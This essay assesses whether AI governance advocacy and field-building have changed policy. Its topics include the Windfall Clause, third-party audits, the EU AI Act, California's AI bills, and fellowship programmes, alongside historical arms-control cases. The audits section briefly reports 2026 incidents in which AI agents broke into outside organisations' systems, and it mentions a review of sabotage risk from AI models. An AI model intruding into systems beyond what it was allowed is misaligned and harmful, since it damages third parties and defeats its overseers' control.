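The best-known study of lobbying in Washington found that most attempts to change policy fail. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a sample of lobbyists which issues they had been working on. They followed the resulting 98 federal issues for four years and interviewed more than 300 people on the different sides. Policy didn't change on about 60% of the issues. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

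Their main explanation was the advantage of the status quo. A bill has to pass every committee and vote and then be signed, while its opponents need to stop it only once. When policy did change, the change was usually substantial.

It is therefore normal for an AI campaign to fail, and failure is weak evidence about how well the advocates did their work. But policy changed on about 40% of the issues, so a funder who sees a law pass after a campaign can't assume that the campaign caused it. Suppose a law had a 30% chance of passing without a campaign and a 40% chance with one, and that the campaign could only help. If the law passes, the chance that it passed because of the campaign is (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 25%.

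In a 2008 article on interest groups in the EU, the political scientist Andreas Dür described three ways to measure influence. Researchers can trace the process through documents and interviews, ask the participants who was influential, or compare what each group wanted with what it got. Comparing aims with results is the easiest, but it can't separate influence from luck. Asking participants can mislead because advocates have reasons to exaggerate their part and officials have reasons to play it down. Most of what is publicly known about Clarke's examples comes from comparing aims with results, though a few cases have better evidence.

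### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a company would have to donate a share of its profits that rises with their size relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher.

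No AI company appears to have signed such a clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing costs a company little while extreme profits are unlikely. They imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and put the expected cost of its promise at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At a 10% chance, the same calculation gives $6.5 billion. Companies therefore become harder to persuade to sign as they get closer to earning the profits the clause is meant to share.

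OpenAI used to have a similar rule for extreme profits, the situation the Windfall Clause was designed for. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit and the nonprofit that controlled the company would own the rest. The Windfall Clause paper came out months later, so the published paper can't have been the cause. OpenAI later abandoned the cap, saying that it made sense when one company looked likely to dominate but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has held conventional shares since the reorganisation of October 2025 and gains in proportion with other stockholders.

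#### Anthropic's fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a plan that looks more like the clause. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline. The fund might give money to nonprofits, pay specific groups of people directly, or help workers affected by AI.

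UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report, put the stake at nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion, after the company's stock market listing in November. It gave the $83 listing price as the baseline, so the board could first enlarge the stake when the share price passes $124.50.

The fund and the clause would pay out in different circumstances. The table assumes a world economy of $120 trillion a year and a company that pays all its profits to shareholders. It leaves out the extra 2% allocations.

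| Company's yearly profit | Owed under the Windfall Clause | Income from a 5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| $600 billion | $4.8 billion | $30 billion |
| $6 trillion | About $971 billion | $300 billion |

On these assumptions, the stake pays more until profits reach about $1.5 trillion a year, and the clause pays more after that. The stake is worth something even if AI turns out to be an ordinary, very profitable industry. The clause would pay much more in the future its designers worried about, where a few companies take a large share of the world's income.

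The fund is also less binding than the clause, which would have been a legal commitment with a formula. The board decides how much the fund grows. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted whoever distributed the money to be accountable and to be seen as legitimate, but Anthropic chose a limited liability company. Unlike a foundation, it doesn't have to spend a minimum share of its assets each year, and it can disclose less. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf described the announcement as more a statement of intent than an act.

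A fund of this kind might reduce inequality, depending on whom it pays. It can do little to weaken the incentive to race, the clause's other goal, because the other shareholders keep 95% of the gains from winning.

The evidence that the paper influenced Anthropic is weak. *Eljött a pillanat, amikor az AI-laboroknak is fizetniük kell a gazdasági sokkokért?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, compares the two designs and calls the fund a modified version of the Windfall Clause, but it doesn't report where Anthropic got the idea. Anthropic also has other reasons to promise to share its wealth, since it is about to sell shares to the public while many people fear for their jobs.

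### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which Clarke called *Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims*, made ten recommendations. The institutional ones include rewarding people who find safety flaws and sharing information about AI incidents. Those for software include keeping records that let an investigator reconstruct an accident, and those for hardware include measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses.

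The first recommendation was to create a task force on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. Audits are a good test of the whole project because a developer can look for flaws in its own system but can't judge it independently.

Brundage led a second group that reviewed progress as of December 2025. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defined an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They concluded that such auditing did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, participation was voluntary, and each assessment covered a system at one point in time, so a software update could make it obsolete.

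The research nonprofit METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues counted this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The top two levels, at which an auditor could be increasingly confident that the company wasn't deceiving it, were not yet feasible.

Developers went further in the autumn of 2026. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic has started to give a METR team employee-level access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match the access Anthropic had offered.

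These arrangements are still voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies have considerable control over what the evaluators see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. Anthropic will also pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. The aim in 2020 was to replace developers' assurances with evidence, but that evidence is weaker when the evaluator has a commercial interest in the client.

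The evidence of influence is stronger for the 2020 report than for the Windfall Clause paper. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, later co-founded Anthropic, which gave the idea a route into a leading company. Seven of the report's authors also worked on the 2026 paper, which shows that work on the idea continued.

But the 2020 report doesn't explain why the companies acted in 2026 and not in 2021. The obvious explanation is a series of accidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic linked its new arrangement to a pledge it made in September and to an accord that AI companies signed at the White House. Brundage and colleagues noted that other industries also tended to accept outside oversight only after disasters. The United States, for example, made approval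 of new medicines mandatory after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Most plausibly, the 2020 report helped to prepare a response for companies that suddenly needed one.

### AI and nuclear command

The *Future Proof* report called for a commitment that would keep AI out of the launch decision and also out of the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the software that analyses their data, and the links that carry orders.

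Governments have promised something narrower than *Future Proof* proposed. When President Biden met President Xi in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement would allow an AI system to analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles, as long as the president decides how to respond. A few weeks earlier, General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US nuclear forces, had said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. The summit statement is consistent with his plan, which conflicts with *Future Proof*'s proposal.

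The statement is a political promise, and neither side can inspect the other's systems to check whether the other is keeping it. It could still be useful because it gives diplomats a common position to build on.

Its connection to *Future Proof* is weak. *Future Proof* was addressed to the British government, which said in June 2022, a year after the report, that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The timing allows for some influence in Britain. The American position had a different history. Arms-control specialists had warned about automated launch systems since the Cold War, and the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision. The new element in 2024 was China's agreement, which a British think tank is unlikely to have caused.

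### Government monitoring of AI development

Clarke's example of a general policy came from Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's 2021 white paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wanted governments to build the capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how people use them, so that officials would not depend on companies for that information.

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both institutes test advanced models before release. This example has the clearest evidence of an effect on developers' decisions. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes' tests found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing the models. A few developers have also let government testers see internal documents and the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which most outside evaluators can't see.

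The institutes cover only part of the white paper's proposal. They mainly test models that companies choose to share and don't track the whole field, so a company could hide a dangerous project by not offering it for testing. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflect different priorities, but the governments kept the testing capacity.

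The proposal came more than two years before the institutes. By the time they were set up, Clark was at Anthropic, one of the companies that share models with them. People from the field also took jobs in the institutes, which makes influence more plausible. But ChatGPT appeared between the white paper and the institutes, and heads of government suddenly wanted to know what such systems could do. Governments would probably have started some kind of testing anyway. The earlier work may have affected how soon testing started and what the testers looked for, such as help with biological weapons, but no public evidence separates these effects from those of the political pressure.

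### The EU AI Act

Longtermist groups began commenting on the AI Act while it was still a proposal. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring or medical devices. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because they have no single use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, was among the groups that asked legislators to cover such models directly.

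The final law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine companies that don't comply. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

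The duties nearly disappeared late in the negotiations. In November 2023, France and Germany opposed binding rules for these models, after lobbying by the AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Spain led the governments that wanted to keep the rules. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus campaigned for the duties, and supporters wrote open letters and newspaper articles.

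ChatGPT can't fully explain this result, because France, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed rules for general-purpose AI in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. This makes early advice from outside groups a more plausible cause than it would be if legislators had acted only after the public became interested. But many others wanted the same rules, including members of the European Parliament, academics, and companies that build products on other developers' models and didn't want to bear all the legal responsibility.

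The longtermist groups were therefore one of several causes. They may have contributed most to the less visible details, such as the separate category for systemic risk, because fewer people were asking for those. A researcher could test this by comparing the groups' submissions with successive drafts and asking the negotiators where particular clauses came from.

If Mok is right that the Brussels effect has weakened, the law will have less influence outside Europe than its supporters hoped in 2022. Even so, of the policies Clarke mentioned, these duties are the clearest case of a government adopting binding rules close to what longtermist advocates had asked for.

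### Which policies last?

A direct story needs the policy to survive until it matters. Three cases from outside Clarke's list show how differently this can turn out.

#### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. By then, the Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule requiring regular reports but hadn't finalized it.

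The link between advocates and the order is fairly strong. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, had played an important part in shaping the order, including its reporting requirements. The advocates appear to have changed the policy, but the order didn't last. The American testing institute, which the Commerce Department set up alongside the order, outlasted it.

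#### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued companies whose negligence led to a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that singling out the largest models could give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. He then asked a group of experts what to do instead.

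Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It leaves out the vetoed bill's mandatory audits and shutdown requirement.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the advocacy group Encode sponsored them. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that formally promotes a bill and often helps draft it, so advocates had a documented part in the law. The veto led to the expert report that Wiener used for the second attempt. Someone assessing the campaign at the end of 2024 would have prematurely recorded a complete failure of the direct pathway.

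#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models by how dangerous they could be and set out safeguards for each level. Most importantly, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In announcing the policy, it credited ARC Evals (later METR) with originating the approach that inspired it, a clearer acknowledgement than most advocates get from the organisation they are trying to influence.

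Anthropic weakened the promise in February 2026. Under the third version of the policy, it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. This is a large exception, because pressure from competitors is the main reason to expect a company to continue when it should stop.

Other developers had meanwhile published similar frameworks, and SB 53 made this a legal requirement in California. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify any material change. The law therefore does more to ensure that a framework exists than to preserve any particular promise in it.

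#### How many people have to agree

These cases fit Baumgartner's explanation of why policy rarely changes. A statute is hard to pass because many people can block it, and hard to repeal for the same reason. One president could revoke the executive order on his first day in office. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, and OpenAI could abandon its profit cap, with the consent of far fewer people than changing a law would have required.

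O'Keefe and colleagues thought an advantage of the Windfall Clause was that it required only the agreement of individual companies, not political majorities. The record suggests that such agreements may not last, at least when they aren't binding contracts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an advocate has a 20% chance of persuading a company to adopt a policy, and the policy has a 25% chance of lasting. That gives a 5% chance of a lasting policy. A law with a 7% chance of passing and an 80% chance of lasting gives 5.6%, which is slightly better even though the law is only about a third as likely to be adopted. A handful of cases can't show how long laws or company policies usually last. The calculation also assumes that a short-lived policy is worthless, which would be wrong if it prevented an accident while in force or became the model for a later law, as scaling policies did for SB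 53.

### The record for each policy

| Policy | Adopted? | Still in force? | Plausibly caused by the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windfall Clause** | No. Anthropic's share fund is a looser relative. | There is no clause to enforce, and OpenAI has ended its profit cap. | Weak. The fund resembles the clause, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic took the idea from it. |
| **Verifiable claims, judged by outside audits** | Partly, by Anthropic and OpenAI. | Yes, but the arrangements are recent and voluntary. | Plausible for the design. The accidents of 2026 better explain the timing. |
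| **No AI in nuclear command** | No. The United States and China affirmed human control of the launch decision. | The statement is not legally binding. | Weak for the US-China statement, possible for Britain's. |
| **Government monitoring of AI** | Partly, through the British and American institutes. | Yes, under new names. | Plausible, but ChatGPT gave governments a strong reason to act anyway. |
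| **EU duties for general-purpose models** | Yes. | Yes. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. | Plausible, as one of several causes. |
| **2023 US executive order** | Yes. | No. Trump revoked it in January 2025. | Likely for the reporting requirements. |
| **California's SB 1047** | No. Newsom vetoed it. | It never took effect. | Advocates helped to get it through the legislature. |
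| **California's SB 53** | Yes. | It took effect in January 2026. | Likely. An advocacy group sponsored both bills. |
| **Anthropic's pause commitment** | Yes, in 2023. | Only in a weaker form since February 2026. | Very likely. Anthropic credited the group that originated the approach. |

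## Has capacity building worked?

An indirect story comes true only if a project leaves the field with more capable people, some of them reach positions where they can affect decisions about AI, and their presence improves those decisions. There is good evidence that the field has grown and some evidence about where its members went to work, but very little about whether governments or companies decided differently because of them.

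### How much has the field grown?

Clarke's guess of about 60 people in 2022 covered only longtermists and was not based on a list of names. The best recent count is much larger, but it measures something different. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 49 organisations that do non-technical AI safety work, including governance, policy and advocacy, with an estimated 500 full-time-equivalent staff in total. The figure is based on a search for organisations, done partly with an AI research tool, and on staff estimates made from each organisation's website.

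The newer figure is more than eight times the one from under four years earlier, but it includes people whatever their motives, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of the field's growth. An early version of the list counted 50 staff at the European Commission's AI Office, 25 in governance work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and 25 at a Cambridge research centre where one researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to transformative AI. On the other hand, the method misses people who work on these problems at organisations without an AI safety label.

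The same author had estimated 100 non-technical staff in 2022, which would make the growth fivefold. But the analysis also estimates growth of about 30% a year, which would turn 100 people into only about 220 in three years, so some of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search. Green-Lowe separately counted about 260 researchers and advocates in the United States alone, so a worldwide total of several hundred is believable. The field has probably at least doubled since 2022 and may have grown several times over.

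It's harder to say how much of this growth field-builders caused. The number of staff began to rise faster around 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, when many people would have become interested in AI policy without any encouragement. Fellowships and courses helped some of them enter the field, but so did new jobs in governments and companies.

### Where did the trainees go?

GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe founded, runs three-month fellowships in which people do a supervised research project and meet others in the field. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 81 people took part in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including technical AI safety. GovAI doesn't say how many alumni the percentage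 covers, and the 2025 fellows finished too recently to have been tracked for a full year.

The figure also has no comparison group. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took about one applicant in 220, so its fellows were unusually promising before they arrived. If 60% of the 81 fellows (about 49 people) found longer-term jobs in AI governance, but 45% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place did too, only about 12 fellows would have their jobs because of the fellowship. Even those 12 might have taken jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled.

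GovAI could estimate the real effect of its fellowships by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected and comparing them with its fellows. It recently built its first comprehensive database of what alumni went on to do, which would provide the data on fellows.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in American government offices and think tanks. Its fellowship grew out of the Open Philanthropy programme that Clarke gave as an example of field-building. In a recruitment notice in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon reports more than 100 fellows and alumni, and says over 90% of the alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. When Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge's charity recommendation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* considered it one of the best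 ways to support new talent in the area.

Horizon also finds a host for nearly every fellow, but this is weaker evidence of success. Horizon pays the fellows itself, with a base salary of $130,000 at the middle level, so a host gets a full-time expert for free. The 90% figure is more informative because another employer has to be willing to pay the person. It isn't directly comparable to GovAI's 60%, though, because Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government, including work on biotechnology, while GovAI counts only longer-term jobs in AI governance.

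MATS, a training programme mostly for technical researchers, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. High retention therefore seems common among selective programmes, as one would expect if they choose people who already intend to stay in the field.

#### Which people did the field want?

The programmes have produced many people at the start of their careers, but employers have often asked for experience. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and got 19 replies. The respondents most wanted the field to recruit information security experts. Those who worked on governance ranked current policymakers second. Justen and colleagues warned that the survey mainly reflected the opinions of experts the centre's staff already knew.

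The respondents also disagreed about how much time the field had to train people. About five thought the next few months were an especially good time to influence policy, while about eight expected opportunities to remain as good for five to ten years and so wanted to pace the work.

Three years later, some programmes have begun to recruit more experienced people. Horizon has added a senior level for people with at least about 12 years of work experience, and a separate fellowship that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. GovAI is trying out a track for people who have worked in communications, advocacy or operations in other fields. Very few programmes train security specialists, even though they came first in the 2023 survey.

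#### Moves into government

Some people in the field have reached senior positions. Jade Leung, who helped run GovAI in its early years and later worked on governance at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. At more junior levels, GovAI reports that several of its fellows and visiting researchers moved to the institute in 2025. It also reports lending staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD.

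In the United States, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in 2021, as did two of its researchers, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR was spun out of, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

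These moves show that the field could supply people when governments wanted them, but not that a training programme was necessary. Matheny had already run a government research agency, and Christiano was already a leading AI researcher.

### Did they decide differently?

Showing that capacity building improved a decision requires knowing what another person in the same job would have done. A list of alumni and their employers doesn't provide that information, and nobody appears to have published a study that does.

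The best individual cases for indirect impact are those where someone's earlier work resembles a later decision. In January 2021, Khan published a CSET report that recommended coordinated controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. He then worked on technology at the National Security Council, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of both advanced chips and the machines that make them.

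But the controls also had support from people with no connection to the field. National security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Without Khan, the White House would probably have heard similar advice from someone else, perhaps with less technical detail. It's also uncertain whether the controls make the transition to advanced AI safer, since they may have encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

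In a second case, Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the group that drew up the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. He had a direct part in writing text that developers now use. Other chairs, hundreds of participants and the Commission also shaped the text, so finding out what he changed would take a close comparison of the drafts.

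Junior staff have less freedom to make decisions. Horizon tells applicants that the host organisation fully supervises and directs a fellow's work. A fellow in a senator's office can explain how a model works, suggest questions for a hearing or find a mistake in a draft, but the senator decides how to vote.

This kind of help can still matter. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (2017), the political scientists Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found that members who had employed the same senior staff tended to vote more alike, and to be more similar in their effectiveness as legislators, than otherwise expected. This suggests that senior staff affect how members vote and how effective they are. It's weaker evidence about fellows, who are usually less senior and stay for a year or two. It's also hard to rule out completely that members hire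 staff from colleagues they already resemble.

Horizon's matching process offers a way to get better evidence. Most fellows receive offers from several hosts and choose one, so some offices that wanted a fellow don't get one. A researcher could compare those offices with the ones that did, checking whether the offices with fellows introduced more AI bills, asked more specific questions at hearings, or noticed loopholes that the others missed. This would show whether the fellows changed what their offices did, but not whether the bills were good.

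### What did the networks cost?

In October 2023, the American press began to cover these placements as a matter of money and influence. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He described a network that was pushing the fear of an AI catastrophe to the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of other problems and to the benefit of leading AI companies with ties to the network. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was using its influence covertly.

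The criticism was partly about policy. The New American, a right-wing magazine, repeated an argument by the AI researcher Deborah Raji against requiring licences for advanced AI. She said that only some companies would be able to comply, so licensing would entrench the firms that already dominated the industry. Someone who supports licensing out of sincere worry about catastrophe could still help entrench those firms.

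Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said Horizon had begun the fellowship as a consultant to the foundation, until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed the fellows.

This answers the charge that the foundation was choosing congressional staff, but not the concern about whose interests the money served. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that the foundation had also been an early funder of OpenAI. An office whose fellow acts entirely independently can still face questions about who is paying.

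The controversy also exposed a difficulty for funders who worry about existential risk. If Horizon chose fellows for sharing that worry, its critics would be right that the fellowship was a disguised way to place advocates in government. Horizon doesn't claim to choose fellows this way, and only some of them are worried about existential risk. But then funders are paying for general expertise in technology policy and hoping that it leads to decisions that lower the risk, when a well-informed fellow might reasonably conclude that the government should speed up AI development.

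The criticism continued after Trump returned to office. In 2025, the Washington Examiner wrote that Horizon had deep links to effective altruism and used its placements to gain influence. That October, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. In August, technology investors and executives had announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. That campaign was a reaction to legislation and would probably have happened even if no one had funded a fellowship.

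So far, Horizon doesn't seem to have lost much access because of the attacks. It is placing 35 more fellows in 2026, its largest group yet. Its recruitment notice lists alumni at the State Department and the Department of War, and past placements at the House committee on competition with China and at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. Horizon would struggle to do this if both parties had come to distrust it.

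Other harms would be harder to see. An official might keep a fellow but ignore the fellow's advice on catastrophic risks, or a well-qualified person might decline a job to avoid appearing in the next article. Bad publicity for one group can also hurt others. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff at the agency that runs the American testing institute objected to Christiano's expected appointment because of his association with effective altruism. He still got the job, but starting it would have been easier without the dispute.

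### Arms-control experts and the ABM Treaty

AI governance is too young to show the effects of capacity building over several decades. The early study of nuclear arms control is a better test than Dafoe's example from 1945 and 1946, because experts had built that field before governments negotiated.

*The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, traces the history of the idea of nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, developed a theory of how enemies could make nuclear war less likely without disarming. They thought each side should be able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither would gain by striking first. Defending cities against missiles could therefore be dangerous. If one country built interceptors, the other would build more missiles to get past them,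 and in a crisis each might fear that the other could attack and survive the retaliation.

By 1960 the group had run a summer study and published its ideas in a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. President Kennedy took office in January 1961 and appointed several of its members to senior jobs, including Jerome Wiesner as his science adviser. The experts also met Soviet scientists regularly at private conferences. Adler argued that through these channels the group's ideas first became American policy and then spread to the Soviet Union.

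The ideas spread slowly. At a summit in 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's country could be wrong. Five years later, about 12 years after the *Daedalus* issue, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two small defensive sites.

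In Adler's account, the experts were only part of the cause of the treaty, because politicians picked up their ideas when the ideas also suited them. By 1972 both countries had other good reasons to stop building missile defences. The defences were expensive and easy to fool with decoys, many Americans objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities, and President Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow. The two governments might have given up the defences even without a theory of stability. The experts' contribution is easier to see in the terms of the treaty, since it would be odd for a government to promise to leave its own population undefended unless it accepted their reasoning.

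The same field also supplied people on the other side. Donald Brennan, who edited the *Daedalus* issue, became a prominent supporter of missile defence and popularised the abbreviation MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to mock the policy of his former allies. Albert Wohlstetter, whose research at RAND had done much to establish the theory, campaigned for an American defence system in 1969. The system survived that year's Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie. A funder who had paid to train all these experts in 1960 would have strengthened both sides.

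Choosing the ABM Treaty as the case also favours the experts. Many of them wanted to ban missiles with several warheads, which made a first strike more tempting, but the 1972 agreements did not restrict these missiles, and both countries built thousands of the warheads. A history of that attempt would have shown many of the same people, with the same access and expertise, failing to get the ban they wanted.

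### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The Nunn-Lugar programme is a clearer case because the experts' involvement lasted a few weeks and the participants described it in detail. Through the programme, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2010), by Paul Bernstein and Jason Wood, reconstructs how it began.

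Much of the capacity came from foundations. The Ford Foundation helped establish Harvard's centre for science and international affairs in the 1970s. From the early 1980s the Carnegie Corporation, under its president David Hamburg, paid for research on avoiding nuclear war and for meetings at which members of Congress, including Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, talked to Soviet experts. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to end, and none of this work was done to prepare for it.

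The opportunity came in August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but for several days it was unclear who controlled about 30,000 nuclear weapons. Nunn visited Moscow soon afterwards and returned alarmed. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on help for the Soviet Union, but withdrew the plan in November because voters wanted the money spent at home.

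Meanwhile, the physicist Ashton Carter and his colleagues at Harvard were finishing a Carnegie-funded study of what could happen to the weapons if the country broke up. On 19 November, Carter, Hamburg, the former defence official William Perry and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution met Nunn and Lugar. Two days later, Carter presented the findings to a larger group of senators over breakfast. Within a week, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower plan, which let the president use up to $400 million to secure and destroy the weapons.

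Here the capacity had existed for roughly 10 to 20 years, and the senators used it within three months of the coup. Nunn had already tried to act and failed, so the experts didn't have to persuade him. They gave him a specific danger to describe and a smaller request that his colleagues could accept. The study's content mattered a lot, but Carter could write it in time only because of years of earlier work on how governments control nuclear weapons.

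The experts also helped carry out the law. The Bush administration had spent very little of the money when it left office in January 1993. Perry then became deputy defence secretary, and secretary a year later, with Carter as the assistant secretary responsible for the programme. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Diplomacy and security assurances were also necessary, but the episode is unusually good evidence that people from a funded field did something useful once they had power.

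The people involved have also had good reason to tell this success story. Carter and Perry wrote about it themselves, and Bernstein and Wood relied partly on interviews with participants. Carnegie had paid for many other projects in the 1980s, and a fair estimate of what its money achieved would include the projects that no senator asked about.

### How other young fields fared

Muehlhauser looked at a wider range of cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), mostly by reading existing histories. He found that people had tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. But the fields differed greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than events outside the field-builders' control.

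The table follows four of the fields he examined through to the moment when governments might have used them.

| Field | Early capacity | What opened the opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bioethics** | Two American research centres, founded in 1969 and 1971 | In 1972 the press revealed that health officials in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. | Congress set up a commission in 1974. Philosophers helped to write its principles for research on human subjects. |
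| **Free-market economics** | The Mont Pelerin Society, founded in 1947, and later a network of think tanks | In the 1970s high inflation and high unemployment occurred together, which discredited existing policies. | The Thatcher and Reagan governments adopted many of the field's ideas, more than 30 years after the society began. |
| **Conservative legal movement** | The Federalist Society, founded by law students in 1982 | Republican presidents had judges to appoint. | Members soon got government jobs. Most of today's Supreme Court justices have had ties to the society. |
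| **Molecular nanotechnology** | Eric Drexler's 1986 book on building machines atom by atom, and an institute to promote the idea | In 2000 the US government announced a large nanotechnology programme. | The money went mainly to other kinds of research, and leading chemists dismissed Drexler's proposals. |

The wait for results ranged from about three years to more than thirty. Bioethics is encouraging for anyone who expects transformative AI soon, since two small, very new centres were enough to supply people when Congress needed them. The free-market economists had to keep their organisations going for a generation, and a field with a deadline in the 2030s couldn't wait that long.

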